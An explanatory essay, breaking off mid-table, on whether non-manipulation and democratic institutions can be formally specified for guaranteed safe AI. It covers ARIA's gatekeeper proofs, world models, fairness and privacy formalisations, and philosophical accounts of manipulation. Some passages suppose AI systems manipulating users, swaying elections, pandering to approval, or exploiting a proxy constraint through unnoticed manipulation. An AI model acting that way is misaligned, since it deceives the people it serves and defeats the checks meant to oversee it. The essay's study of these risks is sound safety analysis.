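# Can non-manipulation and the preservation of democratic institutions be formally specified?

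## What a formal specification is and what guaranteed safe AI asks of it

A formal specification is a mathematical statement that defines which behaviours or outcomes of a system are acceptable. For example, a specification for a lift might be that the doors never open between floors. Engineers write formal specifications for aircraft controllers, processors and cryptographic code so that they can prove that the system meets them. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for applying this approach to AI. Before an AI system may act, its developers would have to give a quantitative guarantee that its actions satisfy a formal safety specification.

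The lift rule concerns doors and floors, which are easy to describe, but many of the harms that people fear from capable AI concern minds and institutions. For example, an assistant might steer its users by exploiting their weaknesses, or a fleet of agents might sway an election. It is an open question whether anyone can write "does not manipulate users" or "does not undermine elections" as exactly as the lift rule. Even if someone could state such a property in mathematics, they might lack the data to evaluate it for a real person. And if they could evaluate it after the fact, they might still have no way to prove in advance that a system will satisfy it.

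### The three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches in which a system comes with a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's output would affect the world. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The proof is therefore about the model, and it applies to the world only as far as the model is right. Under this definition, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring where feasible on the side of including too much.

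The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has a programme to build the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" workflow. AI systems help human experts write the world model and the specification, and other AI systems search for a proof. The system goes into service only after a simple program has checked the proof. In one variant, the verifier runs while the system is operating. Before each action, it certifies that a backup controller could still restore safety afterwards. If the verifier fails to certify this in time, the backup takes over.

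Some properties need no world model. ARIA's example is adversarial robustness, which means roughly that a system's answers stay right when someone tampers with its inputs. A social example would be a rule that every message an AI system sends to a voter carries a label saying a machine wrote it. An auditor could check this from the messages alone. A world model is needed for a rule that no voter ends up with a false belief about the polling date because of those messages. Whether that rule holds depends on who reads the messages, what the readers already knew and whom they ask. The rule is a condition on courses of events, so a verifier can't apply it without a model that generates them.

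Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A robust version of that rule would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm or good depends on many facts about the person who follows it. As an alternative, they consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. But verifying that would take a reliable method of extracting beliefs from an AI system, which is difficult for black-box models.

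### A specification at work

ARIA's first thesis contains a one-line specification in which all the parts appear. In slightly simplified notation it runs:

P( ∃v ∈ V : Harmed(v, W(AI, ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, W(DoNothing, ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

The letter ω (omega) stands for one complete way that everything the modeller does not know could turn out, such as the weather, the faults in the equipment and who is at home. W is the world model, which takes a controller and an ω and returns a whole course of events. W(AI, ω) is what happens with the AI system in charge, and W(DoNothing, ω) is what happens when the AI system does nothing, under the same weather and the same faults. Harmed is a predicate, a condition that is true or false of a person v in a course of events, and V is the set of people under consideration. The signs ∃, ∧ and ¬ mean "there is", "and" and "not". P is the probability that the whole statement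 is true when ω is drawn from the modeller's distribution, and 10⁻⁴ is one in ten thousand.

In words, there must be less than a one in ten thousand chance that anyone suffers a harm they would have escaped had the AI system done nothing. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a revision of the same thesis, uses the narrower predicate Injured, and a medical record could often show whether it applies.

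Suppose the AI system controls a power grid during a storm, and a patient's home ventilator loses power and fails. This counts as a harm only if the failure happened because the system rerouted the current, and not if the storm would have cut the power anyway. The bound applies to the chance that anyone at all suffers such a harm, so harming one person counts the same as harming ten thousand, and saving lives elsewhere does not offset it. A specification could instead count the victims or subtract the lives saved from the lives lost. Both are mathematically possible, but somebody has to choose which measure to use before any proving starts.

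The line is still grammatical if Manipulated replaces Harmed, so notation is not the obstacle. The line lacks a definition of Manipulated, a world model whose courses of events include what v believes and how v came to believe it, and a meaning for DoNothing when the system is an assistant that people already consult every day.

### What the model leaves open

A modeller can represent ignorance in two ways. One is to assign a probability to each outcome, as with a fair coin that lands heads half the time. The other is nondeterminism, which leaves the outcome open without assigning probabilities, so a proof must hold for every possible outcome. If a driver at a junction may turn left or right, for example, the proof must show that the pedestrian is safe in both cases. ARIA wants its tools to handle probability and nondeterminism together. A typical statement to prove has the form "for every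 value of θ, if condition A holds now, then the probability of B later lies between these limits". The "for every" can express the nondeterminism, while the limits account for chance.

Dalrymple and colleagues lean towards nondeterministic models of human beings. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and remark that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. The world model can instead list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier then has to check the specification against each one. But if the model lets any voter come to believe anything after reading any message, no system that sends messages to voters can pass the check.

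A verifier is sound if it never passes a system that breaks the specification, and complete if it passes every system that meets it. An airport detector that stops everyone carrying metal is sound against steel knives but incomplete, because it also stops people with belt buckles. A sound over-approximation is a world model that allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. Safety proofs about such a model also hold in reality, but the extra possibilities can cause false alarms. Guaranteed safe AI can use an incomplete verifier as long as some useful systems pass, but it needs a dependable bound on the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to check), and count only levels 8 and above as strong. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model.

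### Two scales

The same paper ranks specifications and world models by how much safety each approach would give if it worked. The levels below come from the paper, and the right-hand column adds examples for the social case.

| Level | Specification | What it might look like for manipulation or elections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | Human judges go by intuition and preference | A panel marks the transcripts that feel manipulative |
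| 2 | Natural language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | "Do not manipulate users", with a second model as judge |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited, tractable properties | Every message to a voter carries a machine-origin label |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural components standing for human concepts | A bound on Manipulated(v), where a trained network decides who counts |
| 5 | Parts that AI composes and humans audit | The same bound, built from definitions that experts have read one by one |
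| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of manipulation in logic |
| 7 | A complete encoding of all that humans might want, in all contexts | Non-manipulation follows as a special case |

| Level | World model | What it might look like for an electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | – |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model that plays the voters |
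| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which modellers test against human-made ones | A learned family of opinion models that gives due weight to the published ones |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | The same, after political scientists have gone through every assumption |
| 4 | Formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics | Voters derived from particles |
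| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Only rules about the messages themselves |

The written rules that AI developers publish for their models are at specification level 2. Parts of a social property can be specified at level 3 today, and the whole property could plausibly be specified at level 4 or 5. The attempts to define manipulation exactly are aimed at level 6.

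Fewer levels are feasible for world models of people. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a system might use level 5 for its sensors but that such rigour is not available for social phenomena, and level 4 is no more realistic for an electorate. That leaves levels 2 and 3, with level 1 as the fallback. A developer may mix levels within one system, but a weak world model limits what a strong specification can guarantee. If a level 6 definition of manipulation is evaluated on voters made up by a black-box simulator, the guarantee applies only to the simulator.

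### Wrong models and gamed measures

World models will sometimes be wrong, and the paper gives a simple formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and ε is 0.001, which means about one error in three years, the specification holds for one year with probability at least 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 0.69. For a four-year term of office, this lower bound drops to about 0.23. To raise the one-year figure to 0.99, the modellers would have to reduce the daily chance of error to about one in 36,000.

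These numbers are lower bounds, and the real probability may be much higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to a broken specification. The multiplication assumes that ε bounds each day's chance of error given that the model has been right until then. If ε is only an average risk for each day considered separately, the one-year lower bound is slightly lower, at 0.635. In either case, a proof that keeps the risk of harm below one in ten thousand means little when the underlying model could have a 31 percent chance of being wrong.

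A specification can also be wrong in itself. Where a predicate such as "harm" is hard to define, specification writers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property they mean. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". User approval, for example, tracks good answers well enough until a system begins to optimise for it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety research priorities, note that a chatbot trained to say things that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions.

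Dalrymple and colleagues provide a partial defence by requiring a safety specification to be something a system can satisfy completely, unlike an open-ended reward, so that there is a point beyond which it has no pressure to optimise further. But the system usually has some other goal as well. If a sales assistant pursues revenue under the constraint that customers must not report feeling manipulated, the tactics left to it will include manipulation that customers don't notice. The better a system is at planning, the more accurate the specification has to be.

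### Cheap proofs

In 2024 the proofs themselves looked like a bottleneck. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees for even relatively simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and hoped that AI could take over much of it. AI has since done such work at a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the verification firm Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which had historically required years of expert effort. The proofs come to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

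Nobody needs to read all 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had explained that proofs suit language models well because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the model produces nonsense along the way. The same holds in pure mathematics. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that Claude produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task Anthropic had expected to take several years.

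A person still has to read the statement being proved. For Fermat's theorem that is a single line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. The statements for the software libraries were nearly as easy to agree on. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned existing tests into specifications, then proved for 239 entry points that the code would not crash under certain conditions. The guarantees cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and so far only single-threaded programs for one processor architecture in a modelled Linux environment. People disagree more about what manipulation is than programmers do about what a crash is, so for non-manipulation, writing the statement may well be harder than proving it.

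Even for ordinary software, someone must lay down how a program should behave before an AI system can verify it, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times report on the new verification companies. ARIA has shifted £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, written in May 2026, Ammann explains that AI progress had outrun the original plan and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The new thesis still includes the do-nothing comparison as an example of a specification. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans have to audit with care.

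Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification is the right one. AI has made verification much easier. But Bengio and colleagues write that checking a specification against the effects one wants in society is "fundamentally challenging", and a proof checker cannot help with that. If a definition of Manipulated omits flattery, a system that manipulates people by flattering them can still pass verification.

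## Whether contested social concepts can be given exact definitions

A definition of manipulation that omits flattery is wrong only if flattery is manipulation, and people disagree about that. Some would call a shop assistant who praises every coat a manipulator, and others would call the assistant polite. It is tempting to conclude that nobody can turn such a concept into mathematics. But that conclusion runs together four questions:

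- Can anyone state the property formally?
- Would people agree on the statement?
- Can anyone evaluate it from data, for a particular person or country?
- Can anyone prove that a system will satisfy it?

A property can have an exact definition even when people disagree about whether the definition is the right one, or cannot check whether the property holds. "The number of people in Britain at noon today is even" is an exact statement, and everybody agrees on what it means, but nobody can find out whether it is true. Researchers have exact definitions of statistical fairness and can evaluate them from court records, yet they disagree about which of them should be called fairness. Programmers agree on what it means for a program to run for ever, but no general method can prove it of every program that does.

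Even when the meaning of a rule is settled, translating it into a formula is hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of AI agents and calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. The figure comes from very few studies, and newer models may do better. Whoever wrote the English sentence can point out such errors, but two people who fully understand a formula for "manipulate" may still disagree about whether it is right.

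### Undecidability is a limit on proof

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether the program may run. One rule is that the program must never perform a forbidden operation. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook and must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such rulebook can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one.

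The proof uses a program that simulates another computation and opens the safe only if that computation stops, so the program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. Watching a computation can confirm that it has stopped, but no single kind of checkable evidence covers every computation that never stops (the halting problem). A complete rulebook for safe programs would supply that evidence, so no such rulebook can exist. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. To certify that program, the gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

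Two other rules are harder still. One requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds, and the other requires it to eventually answer every request. For both, no rulebook can identify all the compliant programs, and none can identify all the violators.

But the rules themselves are exact. A program p is safe if ∀t ¬B(p, t), where B(p, t) means that p has performed the forbidden operation within t steps, ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not". Pérez-Acle says that each rule has a short, exact description in ordinary arithmetic and lacks only a checking procedure. Conversely, some highly disputed definitions are easy to check. For example, someone could define a democracy as a country whose government has lost an election in the past twenty years. A clerk could apply that definition from a list of election results, but many political scientists would reject it.

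The theorem also matters less in practice than its title might suggest. If programs may run for only an hour, a checker can run each one for an hour and see what happens. No faster checker always works, because a program can run that checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, though, this problem was rare and came mainly from programs built to cause it. A gatekeeper also doesn't have to judge every program; it needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Guaranteed safe AI already accepts verifiers that reject some safe systems, so a developer can reject the Goldbach program and ask for one that comes with a proof.

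The limits set by undecidability apply to lift software too. "Never sends a voter a false polling date" has the same logical form as "never opens the safe", if the modeller can specify which messages are false. So undecidability gives no special reason to doubt that rules about people can be defined exactly.

### The argument from contestedness

A more serious objection is that no exact definition is correct, because competent speakers disagree about which cases count as manipulation or as democracy. A formal specification has to decide every case, so anyone who writes one sides with some speakers against others.

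In the classic account of such disagreement, *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) points out that people who dispute whether a picture is a work of art often disagree about the term itself, whereas people who dispute whether it is painted in oils usually agree on what "painted in oils" means. Gallie imagines a sport like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters have respectable arguments for calling their own side the champions. Although they are all talking about the same game, no general principle settles who is right.

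Democracy is one of Gallie's real examples. It can mean primarily that a majority can choose and remove governments, that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching political office, or that citizens take a continuous, active part in political life. People who value all three may still rank them differently. Gallie also calls the concept "open" because circumstances will change what counts as a democratic achievement in ways nobody can predict. Fifty years later, Collier, Hidalgo and Maciuceanu (2006), in *Essentially contested concepts*, again used democracy as a main test of Gallie's criteria.

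Manipulation fits Gallie's criteria less well. His contested concepts credit people with a valued achievement, and their rival users look back to a shared model, as many democratic movements look back to the French Revolution. Manipulation is not an achievement that people compete to be credited with. Some disputes about it may come from ordinary vagueness, and others from using one word for several different things. Gallie separates contested concepts from merely confused ones. Where a dispute comes from confusion, a writer can reduce it by giving the different things different names.

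A formal specification has to return an answer for every case, but even for democracy, the answer need not match anyone's concept. Suppose a panel sorts 1,000 possible messages to voters. The members all accept 700, all reject 100 and disagree about the remaining 200. A specification that allows 600 of the 700 and forbids everything else blocks every message that any member objects to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest "conservative" predicates of this kind, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The drawback is that the system can't send the 200 disputed messages or 100 of those that everyone accepts.

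This solution fails when one person thinks an action is obligatory and another thinks it is forbidden. Some of the 200 messages might warn voters that a candidate has lied. One panel member may think the assistant harms the election by withholding such a warning, and another may think it does so by sending one. The assistant would then go against one of them whether or not it sent the warning. If every panel member's demands count, no list can contain everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse.

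Another option is to use several definitions at once. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a set of specifications, or for a probability distribution over them. Suppose that definition i has weight wᵢ, that the system violates it with probability pᵢ, and that the weighted average must stay below a bound δ (delta):

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ ≤ δ

It follows that pᵢ ≤ δ/wᵢ for every definition. If δ is one in ten thousand, the system can violate a definition with a weight of 0.25 at most four times in ten thousand. If δ is 0.1, however, the system can violate a definition with a weight of 0.05 every time, as long as it mostly respects the others. Most minority views therefore have close to a veto when δ is small, but the majority can overrule them when δ is large.

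A writer can also define the concept for one setting only. For an assistant at an election office, "misleads a voter" could mean "gives a date, place or registration rule that differs from the official one". Few people would defend an assistant that did this. But Dalrymple and colleagues expect that general-purpose assistants may need broad definitions of harm, and people consult these assistants about many subjects, including candidates.

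Finally, an institution can stipulate a definition. US employment regulators use an "80% rule", under which a hiring process looks suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply, it should hire at least 40 of every 100 women. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turns the rule into a formal definition that keeps the ratio separate from the threshold, so people can accept the ratio as a measure while disagreeing about whether 80 percent is the right threshold.

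People can use an 80 percent threshold for discrimination without believing it is the true one. Whether such an exact definition can be correct depends on one's theory of vagueness. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes three theories using the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Epistemicists think there is an exact number but we don't know it. If they are right, one exact definition of manipulation is correct, and someone might find it by luck. Ontic incomparabilists think the world contains no basis for preferring one cut-off to another, so no exact definition is uniquely correct. Semantic indeterminists think each community's agreed usage sets the boundary for that community, so a definition could be correct in one country and wrong in another.

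On all three theories, a body with authority can still set an exact boundary. Parliaments set the voting age at 18, although nobody thinks people become politically mature on their 18th birthday, and officials apply the rule without difficulty. A contested concept can therefore be given an exact definition, but some competent people will reject any definition chosen, and a proof of compliance with it will give them no reason to change their minds.

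One way to write a formula without choosing a definition is to rely on human judgment. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a predicate such as "harm" could refer to how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. Manipulated(v) would then be true if a panel of these people, knowing all the facts, would say that v was manipulated. The formula is easy to write, but someone has to pick the panel, and the world model has to predict what its members would say.

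### Two definitions of privacy

Privacy is as contested as manipulation, and computer scientists have formalised it anyway. Differential privacy is a condition on procedures that publish statistics about people. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Adding or changing one person's record may multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) is a choice, and smaller values are stricter.

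Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A single "yes" proves little about the person who gave it. But the expected share of "yes" answers is 25 percent plus half the share of evaders, so if 40 percent of all answers are "yes", the researchers can estimate that 30 percent of people are evaders.

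Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever the reader of the statistics already knows, so no one has to model the reader. This is largely why the definition is so easy to work with. A definition of manipulation will probably lack this advantage. But differential privacy leaves out much of what people mean by privacy. If a study finds that smokers fall ill, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part. The definition also doesn't settle whether anyone should have collected the data or who should receive the results.

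Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the context it comes from. A patient expects a doctor to share a diagnosis with a specialist but not with an employer. Assessing a flow requires knowing the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions on which it is passed along. According to *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, this theory and differential privacy are both offered as definitions of privacy as it applies to flows of data.

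Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, formalised what they carefully call "some aspects" of the theory. They used temporal logic, which has operators for "at some earlier time" and "at some later time". In simplified notation, a rule about banks could read:

Send(bank, firm, details of c) → Earlier(Notify(bank, c))

This means that a bank may pass a customer's details to an outside firm only if it has notified the customer beforehand. Barth and colleagues expressed notions from US laws on health records, children's online data and financial services in this form, and reduced compliance questions to standard procedures in temporal logic. A later team, including one of the same researchers, encoded all the transmission rules in the laws on health records and financial services.

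The logic takes the norms as given, so they have to come from somewhere else. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, crowdsourced people's privacy expectations and encoded them as logical rules. This is a workable way to establish what people agree on, but people who have grown used to surveillance may expect more of it than they ought to accept. The rules also miss some data. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the example of bare GPS coordinates, which the norms don't cover because the coordinates appear meaningless until someone works out that they point to a clinic. Norms also change over time. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* describes a hypothetical classroom discussion board that enforces the privacy norms of education just as online courses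 are changing them. This is the openness that Gallie saw in democracy, and the proposed remedy is to model how norms drift.

Barth and colleagues succeeded largely because legislators had already done the difficult work of naming senders, recipients and conditions in laws about health records. A specification writer can likewise formalize election law where it is equally explicit, but no comparable code lists the ways one person may influence another.

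### Fairness: exact definitions that conflict

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right, and that no adjustment to the tool could have satisfied both sides.

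Four quantities are involved. The base rate p is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The miss rate, or FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Chouldechova's identity connects them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

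Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.25.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 200 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 0.80 | 200/250 = 0.80 |
| Miss rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 50/250 = 0.20 |
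| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 50/750 ≈ 0.07 |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely as those in group B to be rated high-risk. The designers can remove this gap only by creating another. If they flag 100 more non-reoffenders in group B, that group's false positive rate rises to 0.20, but its precision falls to 200/350, or 0.57. If they instead flag fewer people in group A, so that its false positive rate falls to 0.07 while its precision stays at 0.8, the tool misses 73 percent of that group's reoffenders.

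In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. If the tool had had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, its false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. All three measures can be equal across groups only in special cases, such as when the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

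*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case in which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. With a cut-off of 0.50 for everyone, the false positive rate is 26.7 percent in the first group and 9.3 percent in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9 percent and also makes the miss rates roughly equal. But then, of two people who score 0.40 and are equally likely to reoffend, only the one in the second group counts as high risk.

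*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that defining fairness as equal false positive rates can mislead. Suppose that police start bringing 500 more people from group A to court, all of whom the tool correctly rates as low risk. The tool still wrongly rates the same 100 people as high risk, but they are now 100 out of 1,000 non-reoffenders instead of 100 out of 500. The false positive rate therefore falls from 0.20 to 0.10, although nobody in group A is better off.

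All of these definitions are exact, and anyone with the court records can evaluate them. The dispute continues because, as Chouldechova writes, fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The case also shows that sometimes no useful system can satisfy every reasonable definition at once. Definitions of democracy might conflict in the same way. Still, the mathematics showed that a court has to decide whether equal precision or equal error rates matter more, which years of verbal argument might not have shown. Before the identity was known, a court could demand both and blame the vendor for failing to deliver them.

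### Who chooses the definition

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to make that decision through collective deliberation. They argue that guaranteed safe AI makes democratic oversight easier because outsiders can read and challenge an explicit specification, much as a nuclear regulator can challenge the assumptions in a safety assessment. They also expect AI systems to help find cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. A citizens' panel could then debate a particular message to a particular voter, which is easier than debating a formula.

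ARIA's 2024 call for proposals offered £3.4 million, from a £59 million programme, for work on how diverse groups could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk. ARIA asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions" where differences are irreconcilable. It funded six teams, including one led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick on aggregating people's safety preferences and one led by Aviv Ovadya on deliberative specifications. In the programme's second thesis, Ammann describes the goal as specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". By December 2026 the programme's open funding call was for cybersecurity, where people disagree much less about what the software should do.

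Collective choice has its own difficulties, both mathematical and political. Suppose three panel members agree that a message is manipulative if it both hides its purpose and harms the reader. Ana thinks a particular message does both, Ben thinks it only hides its purpose, and Carla thinks it only harms the reader. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one, so the message is judged manipulative. If they vote directly on whether it is manipulative, they decide by two to one that it is not, so whoever chooses the voting procedure decides the result.

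The outcome of bargaining also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose a public body and a developer negotiate over how strict a specification should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A specification of strictness s is worth s to the public body and 1 − s to the developer. A standard solution, due to John Nash, is the value of s that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If both get nothing without a deal, the answer is 0.5. If the developer can deploy its system anyway and get 0.4, the answer drops to 0.3. The formula treats both parties the same way, but any existing imbalance of power between them affects how strict the specification is.

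Dobbe and colleagues develop the political side of this objection. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, where the options matter about equally but differ in kind, so that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. When many people with unequal influence face such a choice, settling it is an exercise of power. They observe that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for AI regulation left the "precise technical solutions" to standards, other technical specifications or the provider's discretion, so a committee of engineers could end up deciding what a word like "fair" requires. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep channels open for dissent, which they define as feedback that challenges the basis on which a specification was agreed. They also think deliberation should be a goal of AI safety in its own right.

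This is a good argument against leaving specifications to developers, but a weaker one against writing them. A company that trains a model on its own staff's judgements has also chosen a definition of manipulation, but one that outsiders can't read. Critics can at least object to an explicit specification, provided they can understand it. Few voters can read temporal logic. Ammann wants tools for auditing specifications that would show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, so much depends on whether those tools would work for non-experts.

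Defining democracy democratically is partly circular, because a society must first adopt some procedure for choosing the definition. A referendum favours people who think democracy is mainly majority rule, and a series of citizens' assemblies favours those who think it is mainly participation. Countries have the same problem when they write constitutions, and have lived with it by starting from an imperfect procedure and allowing amendments. A specification would need amendments too, since the concept is open in Gallie's sense, and proofs that take little work to produce make it more practical to verify a system again after each change. But a governing party that can amend the definition of a fair election can change it to permit its own conduct.

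## What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is one of several ways to change what someone does. In rational persuasion, one person gives another reasons and lets her weigh them. In coercion, one person takes away all of another's acceptable options but one, as a robber does with a gun. A coerced person can still think clearly about the options she has left. Manipulation usually leaves a person's options unchanged and interferes with how she chooses between them.

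Manipulation often involves deception, which means deliberately causing someone to believe something false, but it doesn't have to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling him about real recent crashes.

Nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to get people to choose better, are harder to classify. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation if the surgeon says that 90 percent survive it than if she says that 10 percent die. Defenders of nudging point out that she has to frame the odds one way or the other. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the reply that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into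 each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. An AI assistant that compares three candidates is in the surgeon's position, because it has to list one of them first.

### Four accounts and six cases

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and ordinary cases show where they part:

- A charity writes to a past donor that a child is going hungry tonight because she has not given again.
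- A form registers people as organ donors unless they tick a box.
- A shop assistant tells a customer that every coat suits her. She knows he tells everyone this, enjoys it anyway and buys one.
- A patient takes a pill because her doctor honestly tells her that it works, although she could not follow the evidence herself.
- A novel about a refugee family contains no new facts but changes a reader's mind about asylum law.
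- A voter asks an assistant about a tax proposal. It gives him five true arguments in favour and none against, with no hint that it left any out.

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this covers little more than hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, and leaves out nagging, guilt trips and most of what people complain about. A looser reading covers every non-rational influence, including dressing up for a job interview and putting graphic warnings on cigarettes. A philosopher could count some appeals to emotion as rational, but deciding which ones is nearly the same task as defining manipulation.

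Another account treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if its target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This explains well why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people can't reflect on an influence they don't notice. The difficulty is that manipulation can also be open, as when a teenager nags for a new phone.

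On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, guilt out of proportion to the offence, or attention fixed on something that hardly matters. Supporters disagree about whether a state counts as faulty by the influencer's own standard or by an objective one. Suppose a man sincerely believes a false rumour about a vaccine and frightens his sister with it. He has not manipulated her by his own standard, but he may have by an objective one.

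The pressure account covers nagging and emotional blackmail, which attach a penalty to refusing that is too mild to count as coercion. Most of its supporters hold only that some manipulation works this way. Joel Rudinow therefore combined two accounts in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The "or" is easy to express in logic, but the definition doesn't explain what the two halves have in common. Noggle has since proposed that both work by inducing a mistake, and that the mistake of someone who gives in to pressure is to act against their better judgement.

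Applied to the six cases, the accounts give roughly these verdicts, some of which their defenders might dispute:

| Is it manipulation? | Non-rational influence | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-tripping charity appeal | Yes | No | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes |
| Organ-donor default | Yes | Yes, if people don't notice its effect | No | No |
| Open flattery | Yes | No | No | Only if refusing feels rude |
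| Trusting an expert's word | No | No | No | No |
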